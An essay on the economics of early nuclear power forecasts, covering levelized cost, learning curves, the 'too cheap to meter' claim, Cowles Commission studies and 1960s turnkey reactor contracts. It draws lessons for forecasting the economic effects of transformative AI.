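# What the failed economic forecasts of early nuclear power teach about forecasting transformative AI

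## What was forecast for nuclear power, and what is forecast for AI

Between 1946 and the mid-1970s, government officials, reactor manufacturers and electric utilities forecast what nuclear power would cost and how much capacity their countries would build. Most of the forecasts were wrong by factors of two to ten. The errors are easy to measure because most forecasters gave dollar figures and dates, though people now remember the period for the phrase "too cheap to meter".

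AI companies now make similar forecasts of their prices, sales and electricity use. Banks and economists forecast how much AI will add to economic growth, and their estimates range from a barely noticeable amount to a second industrial revolution. It is too early to check most of these forecasts, but comparing the nuclear forecasts with what happened shows how well-informed people, some of them with something to sell, went wrong about a new technology that did work. Nuclear power is only one example, though, and reactors have little in common with language models, so each forecasting error needs a separate argument about whether it is likely to recur with AI.

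### How a reactor pays for itself

A nuclear power station boils water with the heat of splitting atoms and drives a turbine with the steam. A coal station works in much the same way, but a nuclear station costs more to build and less to fuel, so more of its cost comes before it opens. Falk (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, put the cost of building a new plant at $2,358 per kilowatt of capacity for nuclear, $1,499 for coal and $685 for gas. Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment. The study estimated fuel costs at $8 per megawatt-hour for nuclear, $16 for coal and $40 for gas. A megawatt-hour is the energy a thousand kilowatts deliver in an hour, enough to supply about 800 average American households for that hour.

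The owner of a reactor spends most of the money before selling any electricity, and then needs decades to get it back. American regulators license reactors for up to 40 years and can renew the licence 20 years at a time. NLR's *Nuclear* (2025), the reactor chapter of an annual cost survey by an American national laboratory, puts the working life at 60 years. Keeping a finished reactor going is fairly cheap. According to NEI (2025), the American industry's trade association, the average plant spent about $32 per megawatt-hour in 2023 on fuel, staff, upkeep and new equipment, of which only $5.32 was for fuel. Switching a reactor off saves almost nothing, so operators run it at full power whenever they can. The American fleet's capacity factor, which is its output in a year as a share of what it would produce at full power all year, is about 93%.

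To compare plants whose costs come at such different times, economists calculate a levelized cost: the constant price per megawatt-hour at which a plant's sales just cover all its costs, including the return its investors require. In slightly simplified form, the formula in NLR's *Simple Levelized Cost of Energy (LCOE) Calculator Documentation* is

levelized cost = (overnight cost × CRF + fixed yearly costs) ÷ (8,760 × capacity factor) + fuel cost

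Overnight cost is what the plant would cost if its owner could build it at once, without interest, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. CRF, the capital recovery factor, turns the lump sum into equal yearly payments, as a mortgage does. For an interest rate i and a term of n years,

CRF = i(1 + i)^n ÷ ((1 + i)^n − 1)

With Falk's inputs, investors want a return of 10% a year above inflation over 40 years, which gives a CRF of 0.102. Each kilowatt of capacity must earn $2,358 × 0.102, or about $241 a year, to repay its construction. At a capacity factor of 90%, that kilowatt produces 7.9 megawatt-hours a year, so construction costs about $31 per megawatt-hour. Fuel adds $8, and operation and maintenance add another $8. The total is about $47 per megawatt-hour, and construction accounts for two thirds of it.

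Changing one input at a time gives the following:

| Change | Levelized cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| None | $47 |
| Fuel cost doubles | $55 |
| Investors accept 5% instead of 10% | $33 |
| Capacity factor falls from 90% to 60% | $66 |
| Overnight cost doubles | $77 |

Overnight cost can change the result most because it has no upper limit. Halving the capacity factor would raise the result slightly more than doubling the overnight cost, since upkeep would also be spread over half as many megawatt-hours. But the 75 American reactors in Falk's data cost, on average, about three times their owners' estimates. At three times the overnight cost, the plant in the example would need $108 per megawatt-hour.

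In Falk's own full calculation, doubling construction costs also matters much more than doubling fuel costs. His reactor would have to earn $72 per megawatt-hour, rising to $80 if fuel costs double and $121 if construction costs double. His figures are higher than the simple formula's partly because he includes corporate taxes and the interest that builds up during construction, which the formula leaves out.

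The "overnight" cost excludes that interest. If a utility borrows at 10% and spends evenly over six years of building, interest adds about 35% to the bill by opening day. If the same work takes twelve years, interest adds about 87%, even if spending on concrete and labour is unchanged. NREL's *Equations and Variables in the ATB*, from the same laboratory under its earlier name, accounts for this interest by multiplying overnight cost by a construction-finance factor. The interest rate also matters after opening day. The Jain Family Institute (2024), a research organisation, found that each cut of 0.4 percentage points in the cost of capital lowers the total cost of nuclear power by roughly 4%.

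NLR warns that the choice of rate can tip a comparison towards one technology or another. A forecaster who prefers a particular answer can get a good part of the way to it by choosing the rate. Financing assumptions also affect current estimates. MIT researchers expect the next two large reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia to produce power at $78 to $97 per megawatt-hour, on an overnight cost of $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt, but this assumes federal loan guarantees, which lower the cost of borrowing.

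### The learning rate

Nuclear forecasters rarely expected the first reactors to be cheap. They expected later ones to be, because manufacturers of many goods get better with practice. The usual formula is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) the cost of the nth, and b a number that sets how fast cost falls. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage by which cost drops at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32, and after ten doublings it leaves 0.8^10 of the original cost, or 11%: a cut of almost 90%. If b is below zero, each unit costs more than the one before, which economists call negative learning.

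Small differences in the rate compound. NLR now assumes 8% for large reactors, which would cut the cost by 57% after ten doublings. But ten doublings are hard to reach, because starting from one unit they require 1,024 units. When Falk wrote, the United States had 104 reactors in operation. That is not quite seven doublings, which at 8% would have cut the cost by only about 43%. A product made by the million reaches the same number of doublings far sooner.

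Forecasting with the formula is circular, which affects everything built on it. Forecasting the cost of the hundredth reactor requires assuming that utilities will buy a hundred, but whether they do depends on the cost.

### Who made the forecasts

The most important nuclear forecaster was the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1946 law gave it a monopoly on American nuclear technology. A 1954 law let private companies own reactors under AEC licenses. The agency continued to fund reactor research, and it offered companies that built demonstration plants help with development costs and loans of fuel. The AEC was therefore promoting reactors while also deciding whether they were safe enough to run.

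*United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck 1986), an official Department of Energy history, traces growing criticism of this double role from 1960 onwards. Critics saw an inherent conflict of interest whenever the AEC ruled on reactor safety. Congress abolished the AEC with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave research to one new agency and licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The critics worried about safety, but the AEC had the same conflict of interest when it made forecasts, because it was a promoter, meaning a body that publishes forecasts about a technology and gains if that technology is adopted.

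Reactor manufacturers, chiefly General Electric and Westinghouse, promoted nuclear power because they sold reactors. Utilities are harder to classify. They announced what their plants would cost and had reasons to want those plants approved, but a utility that believed a low estimate had to pay the extra cost itself or persuade its state regulator to let it charge customers. A few economists outside the industry, who had no reactors to sell, also made calculations.

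The people who forecast AI fall into roughly similar groups. AI companies are promoters, and forecast both what their models will do and what the companies themselves will earn. Among the banks, Goldman Sachs projected that AI could raise global output by around 7%, or some $7 trillion, over a decade. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a paper on AI and productivity, cites this figure as a sign of economists' optimism. Academic economists base their forecasts on models of tasks and wages. Forecasting groups publish scenarios with dated events, and the best known is *AI 2027*.

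*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) matches published forecasts to three scenarios, and the matches follow these groups fairly closely. The smallest scenario is close to the estimates of the economist Daron Acemoglu and of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The middle one resembles forecasts that financial and consulting firms published in 2023, though some academic estimates are also close to it. The largest is closest to *AI 2027* and to academic work on AI that matches human abilities. The largest scenario's effect on output in 2030 is twenty times that of the smallest.

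Their paper also shows that the categories overlap. Korinek and Charles Jones are academic economists, but their publisher is the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI company Anthropic. They write that the views are their own, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. One scenario, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, would hardly help sell AI. But the paper still comes from a promoter, and a reader familiar with nuclear history would want to know that before reading the numbers.

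### Four things a forecast can be about

Arguments about whether "the forecasts" for a technology were right are often confused because the forecasts were about different things. It helps to distinguish four kinds of forecast.

| Object of the forecast | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Can a reactor produce power steadily and safely? | Can a model do a given task? |
| Unit cost | Dollars per kilowatt or per megawatt-hour | Dollars per token (roughly a short word of text, the unit in which companies price their models) or per finished task |
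| Adoption | Gigawatts in operation by a given year | Share of firms, workers or tasks using AI |
| Effect on national output | Growth owed to nuclear electricity | Growth owed to AI |

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Korinek and colleagues' model takes the share of tasks AI can affect, how widely people use AI and the gain per task as separate inputs, and calculates the effect on output from them. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a conference volume in which the economist Ben Jones makes a related point. He argues that even with unlimited machine intelligence, innovation would have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and people willing to change how they work. Economists call a task a bottleneck if it stays slow or costly and so limits total output, however cheap the other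 tasks become.

The term "transformative AI" concerns the last of the four, since it means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) gave the original definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, with the agricultural revolution as an alternative yardstick. He added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of several ways. One was being able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and for about what people cost. This tests capability and unit cost, but not adoption. Karnofsky granted that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI could meet the detailed one in a year when the national accounts show nothing unusual.

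According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) has since set a numerical threshold: AI is transformative if it raises growth in total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is the usual measure of technical progress. If it normally grows by 1% a year, transformative AI would raise that to at least 3% to 5%.

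The term "transformative AI" is often used more loosely. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained, with some sympathy, that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that consultants and governments were describing AI as already "transforming" business. They distinguish three kinds of effect: change on the scale of the industrial revolution, the spread of a general purpose technology such as electricity into many uses across the economy, and an extreme effect on one narrow but important domain. Nuclear weapons are their example of the narrow kind, and they note that few scholars count nuclear power as a general purpose technology. Forecasters of transformative AI are therefore predicting a larger change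 than nuclear power delivered.

The nuclear forecasts were mostly right about technical capability and wrong about the other three objects. Holl and colleagues recount that experimental and naval reactors had shown by the early 1950s that nuclear power was feasible. Today's capacity factors would have pleased the engineers of that time. The main exception is the breeder reactor, designed to make more fuel than it uses. The AEC gave it top priority, but it never became a commercial product in the United States. Unit cost was far higher than forecast, adoption was far lower, and the broad economic gains that some promoters expected from cheap nuclear electricity did not arrive.

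One reason for the split is that a single working machine can settle a question of capability, but people could learn what a reactor would cost only by building dozens of plants with suppliers, regulators and lenders. Physicists had no special knowledge of those groups. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) see a similar mismatch in AI. Political leaders often defer to computer scientists and technology executives on whether AI will transform society, but they argue that the disagreement over this question depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technologies develop over time.

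## The promise of power "too cheap to meter", and what economists calculated

The best-known forecast of cheap nuclear power came from Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In September 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that "our children" could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. He also predicted an end to famine, fast and nearly danger-free travel, and far longer lives. He gave no price or date, and he said he was speaking for himself. According to *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Thomas Wellock, Strauss told the writers that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, but that "as a person" he suffered "from no such inhibition".

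The phrase, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has since borrowed for AI, promises unmetered electricity, not free electricity. A few days after the speech, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about commercial power from reactors. He answered that it would be "too cheap to be metered, just as we have water today". Households without a water meter still paid for water. New York City, for example, charged by the size of the building and the number of taps and other fixtures. A flat charge might have suited reactors, since little of their cost depends on how much electricity people use. But the charge would still have had to cover the cost of the plant, and customers who pay nothing for an extra kilowatt-hour tend to use more electricity, so the utility would have needed more plants.

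Defenders of the industry later argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms. All commercial reactors use fission, which splits heavy ones. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, made the fullest case in 1980, with support from Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme, but it was still secret in 1954, so he could not have named it in a speech.

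The evidence is against the claim that Strauss meant fusion. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the civilian reactor programme, including the new Atomic Energy Act and the plant at Shippingport. Just before the "too cheap to meter" passage, Strauss quoted the AEC's head of reactor development, who expected industrial atomic power in 5 to 15 years. The radio question was also about reactors, and Strauss replied that the day of unmetered power might be "close at hand". When he could finally talk about fusion, in August 1955, he called it a "very long range" prospect and stressed the "very", so it seems unlikely that he had promised it to his listeners' children a year earlier.

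### The objection from the utilities

Electric utilities disliked the phrase from the start. Some executives politely called Strauss too optimistic. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called the idea "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain electricity prices to customers. It said utilities would welcome many more homes "with a meter in each and every one". James Ramey, later an AEC commissioner, recalled that "nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously".

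The Cleveland objection is simple arithmetic. Suppose fuel is a fifth of the delivered price of electricity, and the rest pays for power stations, wires, staff, taxes and investors' returns. If fuel becomes free and nothing else changes, a $10 bill falls to $8. Even this overstates the saving from nuclear power, because a reactor costs more to build than the coal station it replaces. On Falk's figures from 2008, free uranium would still leave $39 of the $47 per megawatt-hour cost of generation, before any delivery costs.

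Enthusiasts tended to skip this step. William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*, heard the speech and repeated the phrase in articles and a book. According to the NRC history, he expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric dams, which need no fuel, could compete. He was comparing only fuel prices, and fuel is just part of what customers pay for when they buy electricity.

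### Estimates without a power station

Strauss's own agency, the AEC, had been more cautious. Earlier in 1954 it had told Congress only that reactors might eventually produce power at about the same cost as conventional plants.

The cost estimates go back to the Thomas report of 1946, which a group under the chemist Charles Thomas wrote quickly, before any reactor had generated electricity. The report was too optimistic, but several early economic studies built on it, and it influenced business leaders. The AEC's General Advisory Committee, its main source of technical advice, was more cautious, but its view attracted less attention. Agreement among studies that build on the same report is weak evidence, though a businessman who read several of these could easily have mistaken them for independent estimates.

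Academic economists started work almost at once. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), a paper in the *American Economic Review*, separated the question of what atomic energy would cost compared with other sources from the question of how its use would affect the economy. Factories or homes might use a reactor's heat directly, but the paper dealt only with electricity because that seemed the most likely important use. Isard's *Some Economic Implications of Atomic Energy* (1948) began with the inadequacy of the cost data and worked from two estimates. It then examined the effects on output, households and the location of industry, and included technical inflexibility, culture and institutions among the factors that would matter.

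Separating the questions was useful because the second can have a fairly reliable answer even when the first does not. An economist who doesn't know what a reactor will cost can still suppose that it produces power at half the present price, or for free, and work out who would benefit. At least one economist, Jacob Marschak, did so. In a 1982 letter that Collier has published, the economist Evsey Domar recalled him discussing "the economics of free (atomic) energy" in about 1947 or 1948.

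### Industry by industry

Marschak belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago that applied mathematics and statistics to economics. He and Sam Schurr directed the first comprehensive study of how atomic power would affect the economy, *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950). Its three parts compare atomic with conventional power, examine the industries that might use atomic power, and discuss economic development, including the industrialisation of poor countries.

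The industries were aluminium, iron and steel, flat glass, phosphate fertilisers, fixed nitrogen, chlorine and caustic soda, cement, bricks and railways, with home heating as a further case. For each one the Commission's researchers looked at cost and location. *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a summary in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes how they related the cost of energy to the cost of production. The effect on a product's cost is roughly

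change in product cost = energy's share of product cost × change in energy price

If, for example, power is 20% of the cost of a metal and the price of power halves, the metal becomes 10% cheaper. A product for which power is only 2% of the cost becomes 1% cheaper, which the buyer may not notice.

Heavy users of power settle near coal or waterfalls because coal is expensive to transport and a waterfall can't be moved. Reactor fuel weighs so little that a reactor can in principle stand anywhere, so an aluminium maker could build close to its ore or its customers. Relocating can save more than the cheaper power itself does, but it takes a long time because the old smelter still works and its owner has already paid for it.

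The researchers also knew that construction would matter more than fuel to the cost of nuclear power. The 1949 summary describes capital charges, the yearly cost of repaying construction with interest, as a significant part of the cost, but not uranium or thorium. It adds that a plant's costs should stay stable over its life once it is built. Ten years later, the development economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, in *Contribution of Atomic Energy to a Power Program in India*, put capital charges at two thirds or more of the cost of nuclear power, compared with about a third for coal and oil stations.

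Young (1998) argues in *Atomic Energy Costing*, a history of the subject, that scientists and engineers, by contrast, treated the cost of atomic power as an engineering problem and ignored the interest rate in particular. His example is Sir John Cockcroft, one of the physicists who first split the atom artificially. In 1957 Cockcroft forecast that nuclear power would become cheaper than conventional power in both Britain and America. He was also the first master of Churchill College, Cambridge, and wanted to build it with handmade bricks. The economist Frank Hahn explained to him how the interest rate determines how long it is worth making a building last, but Cockcroft ordered more handmade bricks anyway. Young also notes that Isard criticised the Cowles method at the time, so the economists also disagreed among themselves.

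### Simon's chapter and the ceiling on national income

An industry study can show that aluminium would become cheaper, but not how much richer the country would be. Marschak gave that problem to Herbert Simon, a political scientist in Chicago who later won the Nobel prize in economics. In his Nobel autobiography, *Herbert Simon*, he calls the project "my real baptism in economic analysis". He took charge of the macroeconomic parts, and his chapter covers the effects of atomic power on national and regional economies.

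He used two tools. One was activity analysis, which his colleague Tjalling Koopmans was then developing. It describes an economy as a list of processes, each with a fixed recipe of inputs and outputs. Atomic power is a new process on the list. If it makes electricity with less labour and equipment than the old process, the economy adopts it and puts whatever it has saved to work elsewhere. The other was the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for how inputs combine into output. With electricity as one of the inputs, it is

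Y = A × E^a × X^(1−a)

where Y is output, E is electricity, X is everything else, A is the level of technology, and a is the share of total cost that goes to electricity. The function allows for substitution: when electricity gets cheaper, firms use more of it.

Both tools lead to a ceiling on the gain, and the reasoning is short. The figures that follow are illustrations and not Simon's own.

Suppose first that production recipes are fixed, that a country spends 3% of its national output on electricity, and that reactors halve the cost of making and delivering it. The country then needs half as much labour, equipment and fuel to get the same electricity, and can use what it saves to produce 1.5% more of other things. If electricity became free, the country would save the full 3%, which is the most it could save because that is all it was spending on electricity.

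Now let firms and households use more electricity as it gets cheaper. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a price cut of 1% raises output by 1% of electricity's share. People then buy more, so the share stays at 3% although the price is lower, and the next cut of 1% is worth just as much as the first. These gains compound to

gain = (old price ÷ new price)^s − 1

where s is spending on electricity as a share of national output. The two versions compare as follows when s is 3%.

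| Fall in the cost of electricity | Gain in output if use stays the same | Gain if use grows (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 100% (free) | 3% | no limit |

The formula breaks down in the last cell because it assumes that people would find a use for unlimited electricity, and they wouldn't. The two columns are close, though, for any price that a 1950s forecaster could have supported with numbers. The first row shows the effect of free fuel if fuel made up a fifth of the delivered price.

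These are also one-time gains. A country that becomes 1.5% richer over ten years grows about 0.15 percentage points faster during those years and then returns to its old rate. Tybout, in the 1957 paper *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, took 2.5% a year as a reasonable growth rate for the United States. At that rate the economy gains 1.5% in about seven months anyway. Economists now apply the same kind of limit to AI, but they base it on the share of tasks that AI can do rather than on electricity.

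### Would cheap power have created new industries?

A believer in atomic power could reply that a technology's present share of spending may be a poor guide to its future. Nobody in 1880 could have worked out the value of electricity from what people then spent on lamp oil. The Cowles economists knew about this problem. Young's account of the letters between Marschak and Simon distinguishes "economic" effects from "trigger" effects, which are presumably changes that set off much larger ones.

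Tybout's figures seem to support the reply. From 1900 to 1950, American real income grew 3.83 times and energy use 3.48 times. Machines and furnaces also became 2.7 times as efficient, so the useful energy Americans got from fuel grew more than ninefold. The pattern was similar across countries. In a sample of 42, Burma had the lowest income per person, at $43 a year, and the United States had the highest, at $1,857, as well as the highest energy use. But rich people buy more heating, travel and steel, so energy use would rise with income even if cheap energy had done nothing to cause growth. More than a third of American fuel in 1947 was used to keep people warm. Tybout himself noted that services, which need comparatively little energy, make up a growing share of advanced economies.

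A better test of the reply is to work out how much electricity spending it would require. The Cobb-Douglas column already allows for firms using roughly twice as much electricity when its price halves. New industries can raise the gain above that column only if they make electricity use clearly more than double, so that spending on it takes a larger share of national output. For a halving of the price to raise national output by 10%, that share would have to average about 14% as the price fell, more than four times the initial 3%. That is possible, but it would mean a very different economy, and anyone who forecasts it should say which industries would do the spending. The Cowles study had examined the most likely candidates one at a time. The test leaves out invention, since cheap power might have led engineers to ideas whose value never showed up in electricity spending. The ceiling therefore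 weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, and nuclear power left the question open because the price of electricity did not halve.

The argument for new industries looks strongest in countries that had little power. In 1958 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, proposed building reactors there with a total capacity of a million kilowatts within about a decade. In a paper with N. B. Prasad, he calculated that nuclear power would cost about as much as coal power, after deducting income from selling the plutonium the reactors would produce. The calculation assumed that the plants would run at 80% of full output and that capital would cost 4.5% a year. Rosenstein-Rodan thought both assumptions unrealistic for India, which had small electricity networks and very little capital. In figures he took from the economist Ian Little, with plants running at 65% of full output and capital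 costing 10% a year, nuclear power cost 50% to 60% more than coal power. Countries short of power are usually also short of the capital that reactors need in large amounts.

Bhabha also argued that India had to build the first two generations of reactors to reach a third, which he expected to produce power at 50% to 60% of their cost. Rosenstein-Rodan replied that engineers had not yet established the third-generation technology even in the laboratory, and that India could start with those plants if they ever became available.

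### The forecasts for 1980

American forecasters also expected later reactors to be much cheaper. By the mid-1950s, many of them put the cost of nuclear electricity in 1980 at 1 to 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1979 dollars, or roughly half a cent in the money of the time. The American papers at a 1955 United Nations conference in Geneva gave figures in the same range. A panel under Robert McKinney told Congress in 1956 that atomic power could compete on cost by 1965, according to Time's *Atomic Energy* that year. The seven plants then planned or under construction would supply less than 800,000 kilowatts by 1960, compared with about 160 million from conventional stations.

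The forecasters arrived at half a cent, which sounds much more sober than Strauss's promise, by halving the predicted cost of the plants then under construction to account for larger size and growing experience. None of those plants had a record yet. If experience alone had to halve costs, cumulative production would need to double about three times at a learning rate of 20%, and more than eight times at the 8% that NLR assumes today. Starting from seven plants, that means a total of about 60 in the first case and 2,200 in the second. Larger plants could have reduced the number needed, provided that engineers could scale them up without new problems.

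The errors in the two assumptions also multiplied. If the first plants cost twice the prediction and costs never halve as expected, the final cost is four times the forecast. Power from reactors completed in the mid-1980s cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the same 1979 dollars, four to six times the forecast for 1980.

Conventional power was also getting cheaper. Rosenstein-Rodan recalled that in 1956 European planners put the cost of nuclear power about 10% above that of conventional power and expected the newer technology to improve faster. Over the next three years, coal in Europe became at least 25% cheaper, larger generators cut the construction cost of conventional stations by about 20%, and interest rates rose. The cost of nuclear power at the usual plant size did not fall. By 1959 the gap was at least 20%, and some people put it at 40% or 50%. A utility deciding whether to buy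 a reactor therefore needed an accurate forecast of conventional power costs as well as reactor costs.

### Who was right

The utilities were right about their customers' bills, and they needed only their own accounts to make the argument. The economists were also right about national income, as far as the direct saving goes. They had put a ceiling on that saving, which is easier to get right than a cost estimate because it depends on what a country already spends on electricity, a figure statisticians can look up. The ceiling would have held whether reactors turned out cheap or expensive. But a utility could not use it to work out what a reactor would cost, and nobody could supply that figure. The Cowles researchers had seen that construction and interest would matter more than uranium, but this did not establish how large those costs would be.

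Strauss's sentence is therefore poor evidence of what experts believed. He offered it as a personal hope, his own agency had just told Congress to expect rough equality with conventional plants, and the people who sold electricity rejected it in print. In a 2016 survey published by the Canadian Nuclear Society, M. J. Brown found dozens of statements from the period implying that nuclear power would cost more than coal for the foreseeable future. The quotation also makes the failure look sillier and easier to avoid than it was. To order a reactor, a utility only had to believe that the reactor would be slightly cheaper than a coal station over its life, and by the mid-1950s careful analysts were forecasting that using cost tables.

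## Reactors sold at fixed prices, 1962 to 1968

By 1962 American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. The small plants they had built with government help worked but cost too much per kilowatt to compete with coal, and no utility wanted to pay for the first large one. General Electric and Westinghouse then offered complete plants at a guaranteed low price, which officials, journalists and utilities took as evidence of what a reactor cost to build. In 1967 utilities ordered 31 reactors, although no large plant had yet run long enough to show that nuclear power was cheap.

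### The 1962 report to the President

In March 1962 President Kennedy asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a "new and hard look" at nuclear power. Glenn Seaborg, its chairman, replied in November with the report *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962). He wrote in his covering letter that the civilian programme was "on the threshold" of making nuclear power competitive by 1968 in areas where fuel was expensive. Both manufacturers sold light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant. According to Holl and colleagues, the AEC thought these reactors so close to commercial success that it planned to develop only their fuel and components further.

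The AEC had no large plant whose costs it could check. The biggest reactor supplying an American utility had a capacity of 255 megawatts, and none of the existing plants could compete with coal. The agency relied on the manufacturers' estimates, which had converged on about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1979 money, and it expected better use of fuel to save another tenth of a cent. These estimates were no more independent of each other than the early studies that built on the Thomas report. Both manufacturers had learned to build reactors on government programmes, and they were competing for the same few customers, so neither could quote much more than the other without risking the loss of orders.

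Seaborg also acknowledged that the AEC had not tried to judge how research might change the cost of other energy sources. Kennedy did not endorse the report. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, complained that it did not treat nuclear power as part of the country's overall energy supply and demand.

### The price at Oyster Creek

The main source on this period is *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), a California Institute of Technology study. In 1962 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC set aside $20 million to help utilities build larger plants. Westinghouse won two orders with this help, Connecticut Yankee in December 1962 and San Onofre in California a month later. Both were turnkey contracts, in which the manufacturer took responsibility for design, construction, testing and meeting the regulators' requirements, then handed over a working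 plant, usually at a fixed price (Burness, Montgomery and Quirk, 1979, *The turnkey era in nuclear power*). After the subsidy, the two plants were to cost their buyers about $180 per kilowatt, while coal plants cost $110 to $160.

On 12 December 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light announced that General Electric would build it a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for about $68 million, or $132 per kilowatt, with no AEC subsidy. The price excluded interest during construction and could rise only with inflation. The utility expected the plant to produce electricity for less than $4 per megawatt-hour over its life. On that estimate, Oyster Creek would be the first American reactor that a utility had chosen on cost alone.

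The calculation assumed a capacity factor of 83%, but American reactors of 400 to 800 megawatts averaged 66% up to mid-1980. General Electric had guaranteed what the plant would cost to build but not how much electricity it would produce, so Jersey Central carried the risk of low output. Montgomery and Quirk point out that a fixed price also gives the builder a reason to choose parts that are cheaper to buy but cost more to run.

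In June 1964 President Johnson told an audience in Massachusetts that the country had achieved "an economic breakthrough" in large commercial reactors. The *New York Times* reported this on its front page. When a *Chicago Tribune* reporter asked what the breakthrough was, Stephen Lawroski of Argonne National Laboratory said the president must have meant the price General Electric had guaranteed Jersey Central for its Oyster Creek plant. The plant was years from completion, and Johnson was describing a sales contract as a technical achievement. Alexis Madrigal tells this story in a book extract that *Guernica* published in 2011.

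### What the fixed-price plants cost

Other utilities soon got similar terms. Between December 1962 and mid-1966, General Electric and Westinghouse sold 13 reactors under turnkey contracts. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14, perhaps because it includes an order from 1967.

The manufacturers did not publish their costs. In 1974 the AEC released estimates by the engineering firm United Engineers. Montgomery and Quirk compared these estimates with the costs the utilities had reported.

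| Plant | Cost the utility reported ($ million) | Estimated full cost ($ million) | Share the maker absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Electric* | | | |
| Oyster Creek | 91 | 170 | 46% |
| Dresden 2 and 3 | 230 | 413 | 44% |
| Millstone | 97 | 182 | 47% |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | 250 | 448 | 44% |
| Monticello | 105 | 168 | 38% |
| *Westinghouse* | | | |
| San Onofre | 97 | 131 | 26% |
| Connecticut Yankee | 92 | 149 | 38% |
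| Ginna | 83 | 161 | 48% |
| Robinson | 78 | 179 | 56% |
| Point Beach 1 and 2 | 128 | 329 | 61% |
| All 13 reactors | 1,251 | 2,330 | 46% |

On these figures, the two companies lost $1,079 million and themselves paid nearly half the cost of the plants. Montgomery and Quirk call the estimates of individual losses educated guesses at best, because the engineering firm's earlier estimates had not been very accurate. But executives of the two companies wrote to a researcher named Mooz that the combined loss was around $1 billion, so the total is probably about right.

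The loss at Oyster Creek was large enough to reverse the case for building it. If repaying construction takes 10% of its cost each year, construction at $132 per kilowatt adds about $1.80 to the cost of each megawatt-hour at a capacity factor of 83%. If the plant really cost $170 million, or $330 per kilowatt, construction adds about $4.50, which is more than Jersey Central forecast for construction, fuel and staff together.

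### The orders that followed

Utilities were slow to buy reactors at first. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation, describes their executives as strongly averse to risk because decades of small, steady improvements had served them well. Utilities ordered none in 1964 and seven in 1965. Some asked for reactor bids only to get better terms from coal suppliers, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, a popular history.

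In June 1966, after a detailed comparison with coal, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) ordered two reactors for Alabama with a total capacity of more than 2,000 megawatts. The order persuaded many doubters. The TVA, a federally owned utility, got about three quarters of its electricity from coal and paid far less for fuel than the national average. If nuclear power could beat coal there, it could presumably do so almost anywhere. The TVA also had no reactors to sell, so its decision looked like an independent check on the manufacturers' claims. But it had no completed plant of that size to study, and the nuclear half of its comparison must have rested on price quotations and engineering calculations.

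In the same month, General Electric announced that it would stop selling complete plants at a fixed price in the United States, and Westinghouse quietly did the same. Orders from utilities kept rising, from 21 reactors in 1966 to 31 in 1967, before falling to 16 in 1968. Nearly all buyers after mid-1966 had no price guarantee and would have to pay whatever their plants cost.

The utilities' estimates show that they took the turnkey price as a guide to what a plant would cost without a guarantee. In January 1967 they expected plants ordered in 1966 to cost an average of $126 per kilowatt if they were turnkey and $122 if they had no price guarantee. A fixed price protects the buyer against overruns, so a seller who expects to cover its costs must charge extra for it. The utilities were giving up that protection and expecting to pay about the same. By 1976 their estimate for the plants without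 a guarantee had reached $429, partly because of inflation.

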